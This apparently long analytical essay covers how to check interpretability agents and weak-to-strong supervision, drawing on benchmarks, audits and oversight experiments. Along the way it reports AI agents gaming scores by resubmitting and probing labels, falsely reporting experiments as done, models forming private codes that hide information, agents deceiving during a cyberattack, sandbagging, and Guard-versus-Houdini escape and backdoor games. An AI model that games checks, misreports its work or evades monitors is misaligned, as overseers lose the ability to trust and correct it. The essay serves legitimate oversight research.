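The experts' groups did best or tied for best on every task, which suggests that the score measures something real. The score suits weak agents because the check is mechanical. But it can only show that certain heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still be wrong about what they do. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept.

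### Planted answers

An agent can't recall a published answer for a target that researchers have just made. Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 small circuits from InterpBench, an existing collection of networks that other researchers had trained to follow short programs. Khan's team could therefore work out each component's job from the program's code. They left out the Mary-and-John task because agents might have memorised it. Two judge models scored each description, and the team counted only the lower score because they considered it more harmful to accept a false mechanism than to undervalue an incomplete one.

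A different weakness of planted answers is that an agent may find them without looking inside the model. In AuditBench, for example, the agent could often find the planted behaviour by asking good questions, so success with a white-box tool didn't show that looking inside had helped. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues designed the targets in *Pando*, their April 2026 benchmark, to separate what an agent gains by looking inside from what it gains by asking good questions.

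Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. Each input has ten fields, and the tree uses between one and four of them. In a scenario about breaking safety policy, the tree might give "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The other seven fields, such as the user's trust score, make no difference. Some copies learned to explain their true decision tree, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation based on entirely different fields.

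GPT-5.1 then received ten inputs with the target's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the target's answers to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Added to the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
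| The target's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the target explained itself truthfully, asking it was the best method. When it didn't, only gradients and relevance patching helped. Gradients estimate how much the answer would shift if a field changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The results of these two tools depended mostly on whether a field affected the decision, while those of the other tools depended mostly on which field was being examined, whether or not it affected the decision.

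Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any white-box tool can add. If *I* is the information that the tool's output gives about the target's next answer, beyond what the questions and explanations have already given, then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

When *I* is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, a tool that supplies 0.005 nats can add at most five percentage points. A tool that only repeats what the target would have revealed if questioned adds nothing.

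The reader in this experiment was much stronger than the target, and the rules were simple. Even so, when the tree used four fields, every method scored between 56% and 61%, not far above guessing. A research agent, Claude Code, spent 25.5 hours and 78 experiments trying to do better, and gained only one or two points overall. A weaker agent studying a stronger target probably wouldn't do better with these tools. Success on planted rules also may not carry over to behaviours that arise by themselves in training, because those may be stored quite differently.

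### When the checker is weak

A weak simulator can make a correct description score as low as a wrong one, as in the Tokyo example, and with a weak judge the wrong description can even score higher. For example, a test of the feature for circular proofs, which assume their own conclusion, might contain five circular proofs, two sound proofs and three recipes. The judge is given either the correct description, "circular proofs", or the wrong one, "mathematical text", and has to pick out the texts that activate the feature.

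| Judge | "Circular proofs" | "Mathematical text" |
|---|---|---|
| Can recognise a circular proof | 10 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |
| Can't, and guesses on every proof | 6.5 out of 10 on average | 8 out of 10 |

The weak judge prefers the wrong description because it is easier to apply. If sound proofs replaced the recipes, both descriptions would get five out of ten, and the weak judge still couldn't tell which was right. An agent trained on such a judge's scores will learn to write simple descriptions whether or not they are true.

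Something like this may have happened in an experiment that Parkhamchuk and Payne described on LessWrong in 2026. They examined automatic descriptions of 50 features from Gemma-2-2B, written with EleutherAI's labelling software, and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the inputs of features that are better explained by their effect on the next token. Three were unclear or far too long, and two were wrong, including one that described a feature for tokens ending in "u" as detecting "short substrings".

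They then built an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model, and asked human interpretability researchers to describe the same features with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all the descriptions by using them to predict which sentences would activate each feature. Across 27 features, the one-pass software averaged 85.1%, the agent 80.9% and the human experts 58.0%. With this test and two others combined, the humans came first on only one feature.

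For one feature, the software's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%. The human expert found that the feature also responds to "thus far" and to the "to" in "to date", but the description that included these scored 59%. For another feature, the expert's description was that it predicts a next token related to applications. This scored 55%, while a description of the inputs scored 85.5%.

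So a description's score depends partly on how easily Haiku can use it. Parkhamchuk and Payne point out that weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much messier than the strongest ones, and a description that covers them needs qualifications that confuse the judge. They also suspect that many features have no clean one-sentence meaning, which would limit every method. The human descriptions may also be worse than they seem, since the experts wrote them to meet the study's own criteria. Scoring the same descriptions with a stronger judge would help to settle this. If only the human descriptions then scored higher, the judge was the problem. Haiku is already far more capable than Gemma-2-2B, and a judge weaker than its target would presumably do worse.

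The agent learned what the score rewarded. On one feature, it tested four theories, then reworded its answer 45 times for a 2% improvement. It rarely used its steering tool, because knowing a feature's effect on the output didn't raise the score. A simple script beat both the agent and the original software by trying several styles of description and keeping the best-scoring one. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did find that an agent improved on one-pass labels for models in the same family, but they used different measures, so the result may depend on the scoring.

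High average scores don't even show that the model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from a network with random weights can score about as well as features from a trained one. Features from trained networks were more abstract, especially in later layers, but the average scores often didn't reflect this. Running the agent on a random network too is an easy precaution. If its explanations score equally well there, the score isn't evidence that the agent understood anything the trained model learned.

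### Rebuilding the activation

Another approach replaces the judge with a reconstruction test. In a *natural language autoencoder*, a verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. A close match suggests that the description contained the right information. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that the reconstruction objective doesn't require the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting away from it keep the descriptions in fluent English.

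In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested descriptions of activations in Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. The original descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference. The true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive, but the score clearly depended much more on the general topic than on the details.

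Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in small artificial models, where he knew exactly what each activation contained. For example, the verbalizer might write "red" whenever the activation meant "blue", and the reconstructor would learn to read it that way. The reconstruction would then be excellent even though the description was false.

Testing that verbalizer's output on an independent reconstructor, which had never seen it, exposed the codes. The original partner's reconstruction depended on 53–89% of the coded claims, while the independent one's depended on only 8–23%. True claims still worked with the independent reconstructor. A developer who relies on a weak agent should therefore train the checker separately from the agent, even if training them together gives better scores.

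*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a judge that compares each claim with the text the model has read and with samples of how that text might continue. Claims about an author's intentions or the model's inner state, such as "the model is hiding its aim", neither gain nor lose points. This is fair because the judge can't check them, but it means the score doesn't show whether they are right.

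### Does the explanation help anyone?

An explanation should also be useful. To test this, researchers can give a fixed model the same tasks about the target with and without the agent's interpretation. They then credit the interpretation with any gain in accuracy and any reduction in computing time. Because the same model does the tasks both times, its general ability can't account for the improvement.

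The tasks need answers that take a lot of compute to find by running the target but are easy to check. One task might be to predict which of several training examples would improve the target most, where researchers already know the answer because they trained the target on each one. The agent shouldn't see these tasks in advance, or it could tailor its interpretation to them. *Pando* comes close to this design, with GPT-5.1 as the fixed reader.

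This test suits a weaker agent because nobody has to decide whether its explanation sounds right. The agent can't pass by flattering a judge or by writing in a private code the reader doesn't know. The reader still has to be good enough to use a correct explanation, so if an explanation fails with one reader, the test is worth repeating with a stronger one. The larger difficulty is that some safety questions have no easy-to-obtain answer to check against. An interpretation may help with many short tasks and still miss whatever makes a model pursue a long-term goal, and no quick experiment reveals whether a model has such a goal.

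### Checking the investigation as well as the answer

A checker can also examine how the agent reached its conclusion. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, which reads an interpretability project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for other models or data. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by humans.

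MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found, plus 51 they missed. Versions that couldn't run the code agreed with the reviewers only about 45% of the time. The 80% figure is rough, because the reviewers were three of the researchers themselves and only one reviewed each project, but the difference between reading about an experiment and rerunning it is large.

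More than 90% of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility. In a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan described agents that reported switching off components when their code had not done so. One "validation" only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list. Catching such errors takes much less skill than understanding a frontier model, so a fairly weak checker could do it, but that checker could not tell whether a properly run experiment supports the conclusion. Tan, who worked on MechEvalAgent, added that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluator.

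METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it investigated a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. METR had three people and six days at OpenAI's offices, so it gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The work was black-box, using text without access to activations. Most of the transcripts came from an internal OpenAI model that METR couldn't query, so METR couldn't measure the capability gap between that model and GPT-5.6 Sol.

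The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and the investigators took some time to notice either error. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first had been too harsh.

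METR could not rule out deliberate deception by its AI analysts, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It checked what it could by hand, but passages made little sense without long stretches of context. It also concluded that the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tried to measure how far AI auditors can be trusted, using transcripts that METR's staff had labelled by hand. The auditors included recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, while some of the transcripts came from much older models such as o3. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do.

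Suppose 100 out of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with those error rates would flag 80 of the 100, along with 495 transcripts that contain none, so about six in seven flags would be false. It would also miss the other 20 cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not yet when someone needs to catch nearly every case.

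## What does weak-to-strong supervision show about weaker investigators?

Researchers have rarely tested an investigating agent on a clearly stronger target, but they have been training strong models with weak ones since 2023. In *weak-to-strong supervision*, a stronger model learns from labels or judgements supplied by a weaker one. These experiments have the capability gap that most interpretability research lacks, and in some the gap is very large. But supervising a model is a different task from investigating one, so the results only partly apply to investigating.

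### A small model as teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues ran the original experiment at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than any person, and used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a separate copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate its ceiling, the best score it could reach.

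The *performance gap recovered* is how far the large model, or student, gets from its supervisor's score towards the ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 74, the student has recovered 14 of the 20 points, or 0.7. A student that does no better than its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1.

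The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a stronger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
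| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap is small | Recovers less |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

Changes to the training helped on some tasks. One change rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly worsened results for small students.

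Another change was to train through a chain of models, with the smallest supervising a slightly larger one, which then supervised the next. This resembles the plan in which each cleared AI helps to assess its successor. Training through a chain clearly improved the results in chess, where large gaps between the supervisor and the stronger model had been the problem, but it helped little on language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences. A developer therefore can't assume that several small steps will always work better than a big one.

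### What the student already knows

Burns and colleagues attribute the students' success to what the students had learned before the experiment. A model that can write complicated code probably has some idea of whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor only has to show the model which of the many things it already knows is relevant to the task.

A 2025 LessWrong post, also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, so they end up with a mostly corrected version of the book. In the experiment, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did.

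The students still copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the two was large, a student's accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the recovery by 15 percentage points, but finding that point takes correct labels, which nobody has when the weak supervisor is the best available.

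The LessWrong post argues that the effect must eventually disappear, because a strong enough student with enough labels can learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes too. It also predicts that the student will be limited to the level of the best examples in its original training data, which in many subjects is top human performance. Burns and colleagues had a related worry, since their students had probably seen questions like the test questions during training. They found some evidence against this worry in vision, where a strong image model that had never seen a category label learned from AlexNet's labels and became more accurate than AlexNet.

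The student's preparation also matters in other kinds of training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied models that learned from very few examples, from unreliable rewards, or from rewards based on their own outputs. Llama-3.2-3B failed in all three settings until the researchers gave it more text on the subject and worked examples of reasoning. Models were more likely to succeed if their written steps supported their answers, but giving more varied answers made no difference.

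### Agents that look for better training methods

In April 2026, Anthropic's fellows programme published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to find better weak-to-strong training methods. The main task was predicting people's preferences, on which plain training had done so badly. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and read the others' findings.

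Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which label was correct. Results on other data are therefore more informative. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, where it gained half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tested only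 that method there, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so the failure is only weak evidence about the others.

The agents were far more capable than both the supervisor and the student, so their success isn't evidence that weak agents can do research. But the results do suggest giving each agent in a group a different starting point. When each one started with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, they explored more ideas and did much better. Without different suggestions, they soon converged on the same few ideas. Copies of a weak investigating agent would probably start with fewer ideas and converge in the same way.

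Methods from a second project transferred better to larger models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give the full results for the agents that trained bad behaviour out of small open models in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each of ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, the best method also worked on a larger model, in one case 4.7 times the size of the one the agents had used. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 20% for human researchers.

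The comparison with people was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents could revise their ideas, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts.

This wasn't weak-to-strong supervision, since no weaker model supplied the labels. The rules also banned copying behaviour from a stronger model, and 74% of the methods used training data written by the target. The small models could apparently produce much of the better behaviour already, and training made it more consistent. Burns and colleagues give a similar explanation for why students outperform their supervisors.

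### A weaker agent works on a stronger model

Chen and colleagues also ran an early test with a stronger target, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the same ten problems in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, Sonnet scored 156 and the target scored 158. Sonnet could change the target only by writing training data, and Petri, the automated auditing tool, scored the result of each attempt.

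In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and brought the target's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet's solution was picked for its Petri score, so some of its success may be luck or a good fit to that test. The unfinished target model had also received some alignment training already.

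Even so, this is a rare case of a weaker agent choosing experiments on a stronger model and getting a useful result. The gap was only two points, and the agent could succeed without understanding the target, by trying something, checking the score and trying something else. An investigating agent doesn't get a score for whether its explanation is true unless someone has planted the answer, so this result applies best to narrow questions that an experiment can settle, such as which intervention makes the target stop flattering users.

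### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how a weak overseer's success depends on the capability gap. They had language models play games in which a *Guard* tries to catch or stop a *Houdini*. Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, as if it were a chess player. If these ratings are *G* and *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

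1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Houdini 400 points ahead reduces it to about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, rises linearly with general ability, then levels off once the model plays as well as anyone can. The slope can differ between Guards and Houdinis. If a game's Houdinis gain half a point of skill for each point of general ability, a Houdini with 400 more general points has 200 more points in the game. A Guard that would be evenly matched with a Houdini of its own general ability then beats this stronger one 24% of the time.

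They also modelled oversight in stages, where a model that passes inspection becomes the next Guard and every stage has to succeed. Suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage over equally able Houdinis, and both sides gain one point of skill per point of general ability. A Guard facing a Houdini 800 points above it in general ability wins 9% of the time. With four stages of 200 points each, the Guard wins 76% of the time at each stage, and all four stages succeed 33% of the time. If Guards have no initial advantage, using four stages lowers the chance of success from 1% to 0.3%. A chain of weaker agents inspecting stronger ones is therefore a good idea only if the task gives the overseer an advantage to begin with.

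The table gives the estimated success rates for a total gap of 400 general points, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | The Guard's job | Which side gains more from general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
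| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

These figures are discouraging, and they fall further for larger gaps. They are rough estimates, because the models were playing roles and because the calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue and that the stages are independent.

Backdoor Code is the game closest to interpretability, since the Guard has to find something hidden in a system that a stronger model made. Stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their programs worked. Among working programs, those from stronger Houdinis were no more likely to get past the Guard. This is more encouraging for a weak investigator than the 10% figure alone, although these backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

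Later experiments on debate show how a weak judge can get more from stronger models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a coding or logic problem, a critic say whether the solution was right, and a weaker judge make the final decision. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points under the main prompt in three of five pairings. It made no clear difference in the other two, one of which used Qwen3-4B, the smallest open model tested as a judge. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

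Weak judges don't reliably do this checking. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges given no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The AI judges were much more accurate than the people to begin with, so they had less room to improve.

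The debate format may also matter. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with ordinary debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average and made stronger judges slightly worse. A weak investigating agent could use the same approach with two strong models that disagree about a feature, but it would need to test what they agree on, because both could be wrong.

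### When models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models do make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

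In the simplest version, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, they are 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

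They compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) later found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models again had more errors in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

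In weak-to-strong training, students gain more on tasks where their mistakes differ more from the supervisor's. Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks, and found a correlation of −0.85 between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain. The correlation shrank to −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy, so similarity was only part of the reason.

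On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the trained students scored 82.5%, and students trained on correct labels, the ceiling, scored 86.3%, so the performance gap recovered was about 0.46. Scores above the ceiling are possible, since combining everything the supervisor and the student got right would give 89.2%. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the trained students were right 42.2% of the time, so they had learned something from the weaker model that training on correct labels had not taught.

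This is another reason to choose an investigating agent that is unlikely to share its target's blind spots. Using a weaker agent may help, since Goel and colleagues found that the most capable models were the most similar to each other. But a weak model differs partly because it makes more mistakes of its own, which don't help the investigation.

Similarity could still help an agent decide where to look. *CritICL* (2026) compared the kinds of errors small and large models make. Within a family, the small models' combined ranking of common errors closely matched the large model's, with correlations of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. Matches across families were much weaker. An agent could study a smaller model from the target's family to find likely weaknesses, then test for them in the target. It would need another method to find problems that appear only in the larger model.

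### From supervising to investigating

In the earlier example of a feature for circular proofs, a weak judge couldn't tell circular proofs from sound ones. The same model might still be useful as a supervisor. If it labelled circular proofs correctly slightly more often than chance, and its errors had no easily learned pattern, a strong student that already had the concept of circularity could work out that the labels were meant to identify circular proofs.

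As an investigator, the weak model has to come up with the concept itself. If it labels the feature "mathematical text", the target's better understanding of proofs doesn't correct the label. Testing the feature on a sound proof could contradict the label, since the feature would stay inactive, but the agent has to think of that test and recognise that the proof is sound. Burns and colleagues' most encouraging result, that a student can end up better than its supervisor, therefore doesn't carry over, because it depends on the student bringing its own knowledge to the task.

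But an investigator's mistakes are easier to correct than a supervisor's. A student can learn its supervisor's mistakes, and removing them may take more training and better labels. A wrong explanation doesn't change the target model, so another agent can test the explanation on the same model later. Agents can also repeat a noisy experiment. If each run independently gives the right answer 60% of the time, the majority answer from 101 runs is right about 98% of the time.

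Repeating an experiment doesn't help if it tests the wrong thing. An investigator that reasons soundly from bad evidence will find it hard to correct its own mistake, and more research can even make the mistake worse. In an experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people who checked an AI system's answers by searching online became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Similarly, an agent that keeps looking for evidence of "mathematical text" will find plenty of it, even if that interpretation is wrong.

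A weak checker also has trouble recognising a better explanation. Kim, Garg and colleagues had models grade other models by comparing answers with their own. Each judge underrated the models that were more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. An investigating agent can avoid some of this by testing what an explanation predicts instead of comparing the explanation with its own opinion. For example, if the agent has a reliable set of proofs, it can test the explanation "circular proofs" on them without deciding whether the explanation sounds right.

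The investigator can also examine the target's internals, which the supervisor in the original experiment didn't do. Some of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents found combine weak labels with the student's internals. One searches the student's activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates true answers from false ones, then gives more weight to training examples where this direction and the supervisor agree. This method recovered 0.93 of the gap. A weak investigator could use the same idea to decide which of its own judgements to trust, although a direction that separates the answers might represent something other than truth.

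In an early result of this kind, Burns and colleagues trained a simple probe on correct labels to read the answers to language tasks from the strong model's activations, and it was 72% accurate. When they trained the strong model on the weak supervisor's labels before training the probe, accuracy rose to 78%. Training a model on flawed labels can therefore make the right concept easier to find. An investigating agent could do this to a copy of the target, but training changes the copy, so the agent would have to check that what it finds there also exists in the original. The probe also needed correct labels, which may not exist for a property like an intention to deceive.

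A weak agent that trains a verbalizer to describe the target's activations is both an investigator and a supervisor. The verbalizer could learn to give better descriptions than the agent's own. If it were made from a copy of the target, it would have privileged access and the most relevant knowledge, but the developer would be relying on a model as capable as the target. The verbalizer might also have the human simulator problem and learn to say what the weak agent would have said.

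Researchers could measure this with the performance gap recovered. They would train one verbalizer on a weak agent's descriptions of features with known meanings and another on correct descriptions, then test both on new features. If the agent's own descriptions scored 40, the verbalizer trained on the agent's descriptions 61, and the one trained on correct descriptions 70, the first verbalizer would have recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 0.7 of the gap. Repeating this with progressively weaker agents would show how quickly the benefit disappears, at least for features whose meaning people already know.
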